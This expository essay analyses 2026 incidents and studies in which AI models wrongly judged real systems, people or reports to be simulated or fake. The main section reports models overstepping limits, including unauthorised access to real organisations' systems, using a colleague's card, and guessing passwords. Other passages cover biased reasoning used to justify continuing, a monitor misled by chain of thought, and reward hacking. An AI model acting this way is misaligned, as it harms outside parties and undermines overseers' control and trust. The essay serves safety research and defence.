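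A model that always said "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so GPT-5.2's result could reflect general caution. But GPT-5.2 also did best of the 18 models on a measure that gives equal weight to true, false and ambiguous claims. With evidence from up to three days after the event, it was right 77.3% of the time, which suggests that it usually accepted reports from after its cutoff.

Xu and colleagues did not include forged articles, and GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. The newest models in any of these studies are the July 2026 models that judged portraits. Anthropic's judged too many portraits fake, and OpenAI's judged slightly too many real. These results on faces don't show whether the models of late 2026 would accept a true report from after their cutoff or withhold judgement on a forged one.

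## Language models that take real systems for a simulation

A model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake may do things there that it would not do to a real system, whereas one that wrongly calls a news report fake gives its user a bad answer. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models acted on this mistaken belief during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models harmed real organisations by gaining unauthorised access to their systems and data.

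The exercises were *capture the flag* tests, in which the model has to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, the newer Claude Mythos 5, and an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined these three in depth and added a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The models had not broken out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* had to correct its first account on this point.

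The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Mythos 5 targeted a software developer unconnected to the exercise, but caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

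### Details that the models read as staging

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that a website had protection against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It added that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". One step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July post, this was because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) and because the system clocks showed 2026.

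It was 2026, and Mythos 5 had come into use that June. Gemini 3 had made the same mistake about 2025. Real systems nearly always show the current date. Most simulations do too, because they usually take the time from the computer they run on. If every real system and nine simulations in ten show the right date, the likelihood ratio for a simulation is 0.9, so a correct date is very slight evidence that the system is real.

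Unfamiliar certificates are a better clue, since an exercise that imitates famous websites would have to issue its own. But a model can check a certificate, as the research model did. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It then used about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) working out whether this internet was real. The issuer on one certificate exactly matched the genuine issuer, which the model counted as evidence that the internet was real.

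But other details made the model suspect a simulation. A well-known public file store was missing, and a request that had worked earlier now failed in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for a reply from a distant server. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, set in the future.

These details were worth following up, since an imitation may well have gaps. But files also disappear from the real internet, and a nearby machine can answer for a distant one. The model's reasoning also neglected the base rate. Forgetting to close a connection is an ordinary accident, while building a working copy of the whole internet, with genuine-looking certificates, for one exercise would be extraordinary.

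In the AISI incident, the question was whether a person was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulation and asked several models about the developer. They collected 15 arguments they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model. The table gives examples of its arguments.

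| Detail | How Mythos 5 read it | Why this doesn't follow | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | Bait planted by the exercise's designers | Many real developers use these assistants | 90% |
| The developer's profile invited contributions | An invitation to the player | Real developers often do this | 49% |
| The developer approved their own changes within a minute | A script was producing them | People who work with AI agents do this too | 45% |
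| Other ways to solve the exercise looked blocked | The designers must control this person | It assumes that this person is part of the exercise | 26% |
| The date was 2026 | The environment was synthetic | It was 2026 | 12% |
| Independent sources agreed about the dates | The simulation was very good | Agreement is evidence against a simulation | 1% |

The argument in the last row is rare. Like the idea of fortuitous data, it makes a good fit suspicious too, so nothing could count as evidence that a system is real.

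All 15 arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reasoning towards the answer it needed. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real. Arguments that the developer was real were therefore more likely to be sound, and a list of bad arguments would lean towards the false conclusion anyway. Comparing models avoids this problem, because they all answered questions about the same developer. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

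### How signs of reality became part of the exercise

After Mythos 5 published software on a real public registry, security companies' automated scanners examined it. This outside traffic should have been strong evidence that the registry was real, but the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. When it found real internet domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

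The research model did the same with the machines next to its target. They belonged to unrelated organisations, but it decided that they were targets set up for other competitors. This is the last step of anomaly hunting, in which someone treats evidence against a fabrication as part of it. Each discovery meant that the supposed simulation had to be larger and more expensive to build, just as the Oklahoma City theory had to grow to include the FBI and the press. Neither model seems to have treated this as a reason to doubt that the systems were simulated.

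In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 gave up only part of its theory that it was in a simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Both points were correct, but Mythos 5 still treated the people on GitHub, which hosted the developer's project, as characters in the exercise.

Anthropic later found both versions of the theory when it gave Mythos 5 simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. In 76% of the runs with severely harmful actions, the model treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies it met were bots or actors. It did not say that both were real in any of the severely harmful runs.

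The model may also have come to treat a guess as fact because of its own notes. When a run becomes too long for a model to work from in full, the model writes a summary and continues from that. This is called *compaction*. In the AISI incident, the summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things. A model that starts from such a summary can't tell that the idea that the developer was simulated began as a guess.

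The reasoning also misled a second model. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts and reports dangerous behaviour, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the chain of thought led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when the chain of thought was removed.

### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of reality by showing separate copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident. Each copy saw one result, without the preceding context, and had to say whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's chain of thought clearly labelled only 1.1% of them as signs of the real internet.

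These figures aren't directly comparable, because the copies had to answer a question about every result, while the original model was working on its task and wasn't asked. In 27% of cases it didn't say whether the result was real, which lowers the 1.1% figure without showing that it misjudged anything. But this can't explain most of the gap. In another 72% of cases the model described the result as part of the simulation, so among the results on which it took a position, it called about 1.5% real. It may have called some of the others simulated merely out of habit.

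The copies also lacked information that the original model had. The original had been told that there was no internet access, and the first machines it dealt with really were part of an exercise. Suppose that these facts made the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that the model then saw a result ten times more probable on a real system. Updating correctly, it would raise the probability of a real system from 1% to only about 9%, and could go on believing in the simulation. A copy that started at even odds and updated the same way would put the probability of a real system at 91%.

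A second result of the same strength would bring the original model to about even odds, if the two were independent. Mythos 5 saw far more than two such results. They weren't fully independent, since a good enough simulation would produce all of them, but Mythos 5's confidence should still have fallen as they accumulated.

The research model allows a fairer comparison, because Anthropic looked only at the period when the model was deliberating about whether it was in a simulation. Fresh copies judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. The original model had judged that 31% did, that 38% pointed to a simulation, and that 24% was ambiguous. The copies again lacked the context, so part of this gap may be legitimate too. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the first verdict wasn't a fluke.

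### How commitment to a plan changed the answers

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure was around 60% for the next hundred actions and about 15% by action 250. It fell to almost zero after the first compaction and stayed there while the model carried out the plan. After the second compaction, it rose to about 40%.

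The model discovered nothing that explains the fall, since most of what it saw in the meantime pointed to a real internet. The jump came with only a new summary of the same events, which shouldn't make anyone much less sure that they are in a simulation. The model's answers therefore seem to have depended heavily on how its notes described the situation.

Two smaller effects are consistent with this. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers immediately after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence. It also admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

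In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The questioner pointed out that it had promised not to take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model answered that 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. It had received no new evidence about the target, only a reason to want a lower estimate. In 56% of such cases, the model withdrew its admission that the target might be real and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited what it was doing.

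Reminders of the rules also quickly became less effective. Anthropic replayed the run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a message saying that the model must not touch any system its task hadn't named. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the message. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", but the model may simply give more weight to recent text of any kind. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

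### Adding evidence that the systems were real

If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it believed the systems were simulated, better evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*, which means going back to one point in a transcript, changing what the model has just read, and letting it continue from there many times.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, it reasoned in about 11% of unaltered replays that the target might be real. This rose to 88% when Anthropic added realistic details such as genuine certificate information. But the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays in both conditions. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real thing "or a very complete simulation" and was "proceeding regardless". The added details also made no significant difference to its actions at an earlier point, before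 it had done any harm.

A blunt statement worked much better. Anthropic added a line to the output saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not an imitation. The model never carried out its original plan in these replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place where it could do the same thing.

The research model also responded to plain statements. In the original run, it eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped. Anthropic's July post had counted this in the model's favour, but the replays suggest it was partly luck. In replays from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when its reasoning began with a sentence saying that the company was real.

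Even a low chance of stopping adds up over many actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If its decision depended on the same considerations each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Järviniemi and colleagues got a more worrying result from the AISI incident. They edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 trials. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

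The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, because a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in only one of them. The placement of the statement probably explains the difference. Anthropic put it in the latest output, just before the model's next move, while AISI put it in a long summary of earlier work, among other material that described a plan already under way. This explanation is consistent with how quickly the reminders lost their effect.

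Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also continued in situations where they said, when asked, that they would be harming a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not in the others.

### Reasonable belief, biased reasoning or indifference

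In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty test environment, saying the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulations. There is a good case for this explanation of how the runs began, since sealed exercises are common and often contain realistic details, and a model should normally trust what its instructions tell it about its surroundings. It explains less about the AISI incident, where the testers had turned on internet access themselves.

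By September, Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the errors to *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is already doing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly explained the AISI incident as "motivated reasoning". They worked separately but discussed their findings with Anthropic, so the agreement is not completely independent.

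The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 gave different answers from the same evidence. The research model's admission of bias is weaker evidence. When Anthropic asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its mind about the simulation. But Anthropic had already told it, in the question, that it treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away the rest. Models tend to agree with their users, and many would probably accept this criticism even if it were unfair.

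Anthropic added an instruction saying that the research model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then stopped in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that it was not particularly inclined to attack anyone, and that the simulation theory had been useful because the task was impossible and the instructions gave no way to end it.

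A third possibility is that Mythos 5 didn't much care whether its targets were real. Its behaviour stayed the same while its stated doubts rose from 11% to 88%, and it never tested the question systematically. Anthropic found five places where it responded to a sign that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work either way. But these were all practical remarks, made when it was not considering anything harmful. Complete indifference is also hard to reconcile with the replays in which one clear sentence made it drop its plan.

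These readings are compatible. The model's belief that it was in a simulation was reasonable at the start, but it then discounted the evidence against it. It also seems to have been willing to continue unless it was certain that the target was real, when it should have stopped unless it was certain that the target was not. Even an honest estimate of a 5% chance that the target was real would not have justified continuing. Someone who takes twenty such risks will, on average, hit one real target, and the model stood to gain only the answer to an exercise. Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, already includes advice for a model that suspects a test, which is "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

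METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be able to say more. In September it agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI is giving it access to the transcripts from AISI's own incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents by early December. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based solely on that risk report.

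### What the models' internal states add

If Mythos 5 secretly represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, its reasoning would be more like a pretext than a mistake. Anthropic looked for this with two *interpretability* tools, which try to interpret the numbers a network produces as it works. A *natural language autoencoder* turns these numbers into a paragraph of explanation. The *template lens* measures how closely the numbers resemble the average pattern that comes just before a given word.

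The model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 points in the run. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's explanation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparable sentences.

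Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These phrases may only describe the text, since the model was writing out a case for continuing.

The autoencoder can also invent things, and the 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder reports a real environment by mistake. Many of the systems were real, and the model had just read their output, so some trace of this in its internal state is unsurprising. That trace may not be a belief the model was concealing. Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive on their own, and they add little to what the replays had already shown.

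### A model that knew the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 did harm without theorizing that it was in a simulation. After spending most of its run on the intended target without finding the flag, it discovered a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. It described the real company's site as a real website with real users, but went ahead because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

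Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at various points in the transcript. In 89% of its answers, the model said it was dealing with a real operating company, and in 75% it also said it had authorisation. The explanation it rated most likely, with an average probability of 47%, was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

The model's evidence was that it could reach the site and that the names matched. Invented company names often resemble real ones, so anyone who searches the whole internet for a match will eventually find one. Like anomaly hunters, the model took a coincidence as a sign of design, but it inferred that it had permission rather than that something was fake.

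| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still engaged with the company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the system was real made no difference because the model already accepted that it was. Evidence about permission made a large difference, and most of the 23% consisted of reading pages or data without changing anything. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

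The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as connected with the exercise. It had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software stopped it each time. Correcting a model's belief about what is real would therefore have prevented only some of these incidents.

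### Testing newer models in a simulation

Anthropic and AISI both tested whether newer models would do the same, using simulated environments for safety. In 150 runs of Anthropic's imitation exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios, several times each for most models, and counted attempts to carry an attack on an outsider through to its final stage. Mythos 5 made such an attempt in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

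A model that calls these environments simulated is right. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and they were. Its harmful actions there may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat systems it believed were real. But those actions still violated its instructions, and Mythos 5 has been equally sure that it was in a simulation when it was not.

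The newer Claude models pose the opposite problem, because they more often suspect that their conduct is being tested and may behave well for that reason. A model that recognizes a staged test from good evidence and one that calls everything staged will give the same answer in a simulation. Their answers differ only in real settings, where even a low rate of false alarms matters. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal working traffic showed signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation. At that rate, a million real tasks would include about 7,600 in which the model at least raised the possibility that its surroundings were not real.

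## How models can be trained and instructed to weigh odd details

Language models learn much of their work in simulated websites, companies and computer systems, where they are often right to conclude that something is fake, but after release that conclusion is usually wrong. Better training and clearer instructions seem to help, though most of the evidence on training comes from one company's tests of its own models, and those tests are also simulations.

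### Why a clue that works in training fails in use

Suppose simulated web shops are nine times as likely as real ones to accept any credit card number. If half of the shops in training are simulated, this clue raises the probability that a shop is simulated from 50% to 90%. A model that classifies every shop with the clue as a simulation will be right nine times in ten.

After release, perhaps only 1% of the sites the model visits are simulated. The clue still has a likelihood ratio of 9, but at this lower base rate it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%, so the same answer is wrong eleven times in twelve.

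Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the cybersecurity incidents. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Anthropic is also concerned that models may infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation. In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had no card of its own, but could see a colleague's. It noted that using this card might be financial misuse, then used it on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. The model was right about the sandbox, so scoring the accuracy of that belief would not have discouraged it from using the card.

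### The search for a cause

Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning and found mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, 42% included an argument that the tests wouldn't detect a violation, while only 0.5% included an argument that nothing was real.

A narrower search found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes were tasks where it operated a website or program through the screen. Some of the tasks were faulty and had no solution, and the model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts or made up data instead.

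If training had rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common over time. But in the affected groups of tasks, it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, yet behaved much better in later tests. Anthropic therefore found no single root cause.

These results don't rule out the base-rate explanation. A model could learn from millions of episodes that strange settings are usually simulated, even if it never mentions the subject in any of them, and a search of its written reasoning would miss that.

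Another possible cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes training environments that accidentally rewarded guessing login details. The guessing spread to other environments, and Anthropic removed the environments that had rewarded it from later training runs.

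In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to take such shortcuts. That version attacked an imitation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rewarding shortcuts can therefore make attacks more likely. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight, so the experiment doesn't explain why it did worse than the others elsewhere.

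### Training a model to accept failure

In two of the incidents, the task had become impossible and the model kept looking for a way to finish it. Anthropic now creates impossible tasks by adding a legitimate obstacle that blocks the solution to an ordinary training task. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle, so it gains nothing by deciding that the obstacle is fake.

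Anthropic had early versions of these environments when it trained Mythos 5, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made models lazy. It now considers this a mistake and no longer thinks the environments did much to cause laziness.

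That comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the environments, because the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model saved partway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of these environments. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. Another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

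| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved partway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| The same copy after training with more of these environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

Ordinary training lowered the mean by 1.1 points and training with the extra environments lowered it by 2.4, so the environments account for at most about 1.3 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary between runs. The scenarios were also simulations, so the scores measure whether a model argued fairly, not whether it would recognise a real system.

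Newer models do much better on the same kind of test. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.6, compared with 4.5 to 5.9 for most older Claude models. The improvement wasn't steady: Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, but its successor, Mythos 5, averaged about 4. These models also differ in many ways besides their alignment training. But Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them, so it can't have tuned them to this test.

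A model's score for biased reasoning doesn't determine how it behaves. Opus 4.6 was among the worst models for biased reasoning, but it took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs of the imitation hacking exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Training has to address both how a model reaches its conclusions and what it does with them.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A model that learns to give up on impossible hacking exercises may still call a genuine photograph fake. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined how far such lessons carry over to other situations by studying a different fault. Some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research to achieve their goals in invented dilemmas.

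The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving properly in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in a broad audit of other situations. Training on close imitations of the test had raised the test score without reducing misconduct in such audits. That is dangerous because the developer can no longer see the problem.

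Training on documents can help too. Texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

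If this applies to odd details, training Mythos 5 on thousands of exercises like the one it got wrong would mainly improve its behaviour in such exercises. Explaining to the model why an unfamiliar certificate proves little, and having it practise the same reasoning on news reports, photographs and contracts, should help more. But these experiments concerned ethical misconduct, mostly in smaller models, and weighing evidence may be a different kind of skill. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

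### Briefing people and models on misinformation

A developer can also give a model advice about evidence without retraining it. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, published in October 2026, tested whether knowing the usual misinformation tactics improves the judgement of people and models. The researchers analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the tactics used in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear. Their briefing explained how common each group was and which tended to occur together. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not by itself make a claim false.

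OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing the parts of 50 American adults, rated the believability of 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its knowledge cutoff. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, with 7 the most believable. The *discernment gap* is the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones.

| Briefing | Discernment gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| A prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 |
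| The reminder alone | 1.00 |
| The tactics alone | 1.61 |
| The tactics and the reminder | 2.06 |

The full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered the average rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63, so it didn't just make the model more suspicious.

When the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on false claims it had no factual basis for judging, the tactics alone cut its discernment gap from 0.88 to 0.44, because only its belief in true claims fell. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. Without the reminder, Gemini may have treated each tactic as proof of falsehood, although honest journalists also quote authorities and report frightening events. A list of suspicious signs can make a model worse at telling true claims from false ones unless it also learns that each sign is weak evidence.

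The results for people were weaker. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points on average, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims and close to zero on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in every group, so there was no sign of general distrust. But 15% of those assigned to learn the tactics dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

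GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising writing style, and the briefing may work less well on lies that people write.

### A proposed training design

The impossible tasks teach a model to stop, and the briefing helps it rank claims. A developer could also train a model directly to estimate how likely something is to be fake. The design below is a proposal that still needs testing.

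The training material would contain real and fabricated items of many kinds, some of each with odd details and some without, in realistic proportions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are fabricated, and an odd detail appears in 45% of the fabricated items and 5% of the real ones, so the likelihood ratio is again 9.

| | Fabricated | Real | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an odd detail | 45 | 495 | 8.3% |
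| Without an odd detail | 55 | 9,405 | 0.6% |

An anomaly hunter mistakes the 495 real items with odd details for fabrications. Developers should collect these details from genuine records, because a model might learn to recognise invented ones. The model can learn from the 55 clean fabrications that a careful forgery may contain nothing strange.

The model would give the probability that each item is fabricated, and the developer would score it for calibration with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for a fabricated item, 0 for a real one). For a real item, a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81, while a probability of 10% gets only 0.01. For a fabricated item, these penalties are reversed.

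A model that always answers 90% for the 540 items with an odd detail gets an average penalty of 0.74. If it always answers 8.3%, the true probability, it gets 0.076, the lowest average penalty possible with a fixed answer.

However, always answering 0% gives an average penalty of 0.083, which is hardly worse, so the score offers little incentive to find rare forgeries. The model would also see few forgeries in training. A developer could give it more practice, while keeping the incentives of a 1% base rate, by making half of the training items fabricated and multiplying the penalties by 0.02 for fabricated items and 1.98 for real ones. The developer would still need to check separately how many forgeries the model catches.

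The base rate of fabrication varies by setting. A photograph from a news agency is less likely to be fake than a stranger's screenshot, and a company in a hacking exercise is probably invented. Training items should therefore state where the material came from, and the share of fabrications should differ by source. The model would then learn to draw different conclusions from the same odd detail depending on its source.

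Pairs of tasks with identical evidence could reveal motivated reasoning, which Anthropic defines as reaching conclusions that suit the task and would change if the task were different. Suppose a model puts the probability that a system is simulated at 30% when it only has to describe the system, and at 80% when it must attack the system to finish its task. At least one of these estimates is wrong, whether or not the system is real.

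A model's actions need to be scored separately from its judgement, because Mythos 5 continued about as often when it had strong doubts as when it had few. In training, a developer can penalise an attack on a simulated outsider. For safety, the model would have to study real systems through recordings of their output. Recordings can't respond to the model's actions, so they are better for training its judgement than its conduct.

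Even a well-calibrated model may not tell people what it believes. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 asserts false claims more readily than recent Claude models when its system prompt calls for them, including the claim that the moon landing was faked. In its chain of thought, the model recognises that these claims are false but treats the request as fairly harmless.

### What instructions can add

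OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists several ways to limit the impact of a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working on its own should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is sensible, but a model that wrongly decides nothing is real will think there are no such effects to control. Claude's constitution advises behaving as if the consequences may be real, which deals with that case if the model follows the advice.

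Developers should also tell models their knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for Mythos 5.1 is June 2026, so it shouldn't treat a date in early 2026 as odd, but people may still be using it in 2027. Giving a model the current date isn't always enough. Gemini 3 had the correct date in its instructions and still treated a newsletter as fiction. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model saw the date 1 August 2026 and concluded that it couldn't be on the real internet, because it believed the year was 2025.

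A better instruction would also explain what to expect: "Your training data ends around June 2026, and people will use you long after that. You will see later dates and unfamiliar names, products and events. These are normal, not signs of forgery or testing." A developer could test the instruction by showing a model genuine and forged reports from after its cutoff, with and without the instruction. If the instruction only made the model more trusting, the model would accept more forged reports as well as more genuine ones.

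Another approach is to judge each piece of evidence separately before combining the judgements. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most signs of a real system when shown them one at a time. For each result, a developer could ask a fresh copy how probable that result would be on a real system and how probable it would be in a simulation. A program could then combine the likelihood ratios with the base rate, which a copy can't infer from a single result.

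Suppose the probability that a system is real starts at 1%, and each result is ten times as probable if the system is real as if it isn't. Three independent results then raise the probability to 91%. If all three have the same cause, such as one very accurate imitation of a website, they should count as one result, and the probability is about 9%. Someone must judge which results are independent, and a biased model could misjudge that too. Like Hu and colleagues' check for direct support, the method would also miss conclusions that depend on several pieces of evidence together. It requires many extra runs of the model, so it is most suitable just before an action that could do serious harm.

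The timing of an instruction also matters. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time after a reminder of the task's limits, but only 55% of the time once another turn had passed. Having software repeat such a rule before every risky action should therefore work better than stating it once at the start.

The option of ending a task without penalty also works better early. The research model always took this option soon after losing its target. When the replay began later, while the model was already working out whether the internet was real, it took the option within ten turns only 40% of the time.

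### Acting when the doubt remains

"Stop if the target is real" is a weak rule because the model decides whether the target is real. Anthropic asked the research model what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said it would not proceed in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

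A safer rule is for the model to act as if harm may be real whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 at one point gave a 5% chance that its target was real. Suppose that finishing an exercise gains 1 point and breaking into a real company loses 1,000. Going ahead has an expected gain of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95 points, and an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 points.

The gain exceeds the loss only if the chance that the target is real is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Mythos 5 later lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, which is still at least ten times too high. Under this rule, a model could go ahead only if it were wrong less than once in every 1,000 times it called a target simulated, and the incidents give little reason to trust any model's judgement that far. A model also has less reason to bias its estimate downward if no plausible estimate would be low enough for it to go ahead.

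The points are invented, but the threshold will be very low whenever the possible harm is much larger than the gain. By the same calculation, the model can continue if the possible harm is small. Reading a public web page does no damage even if the page is real, so a model could read it while asking its operator about anything more serious.

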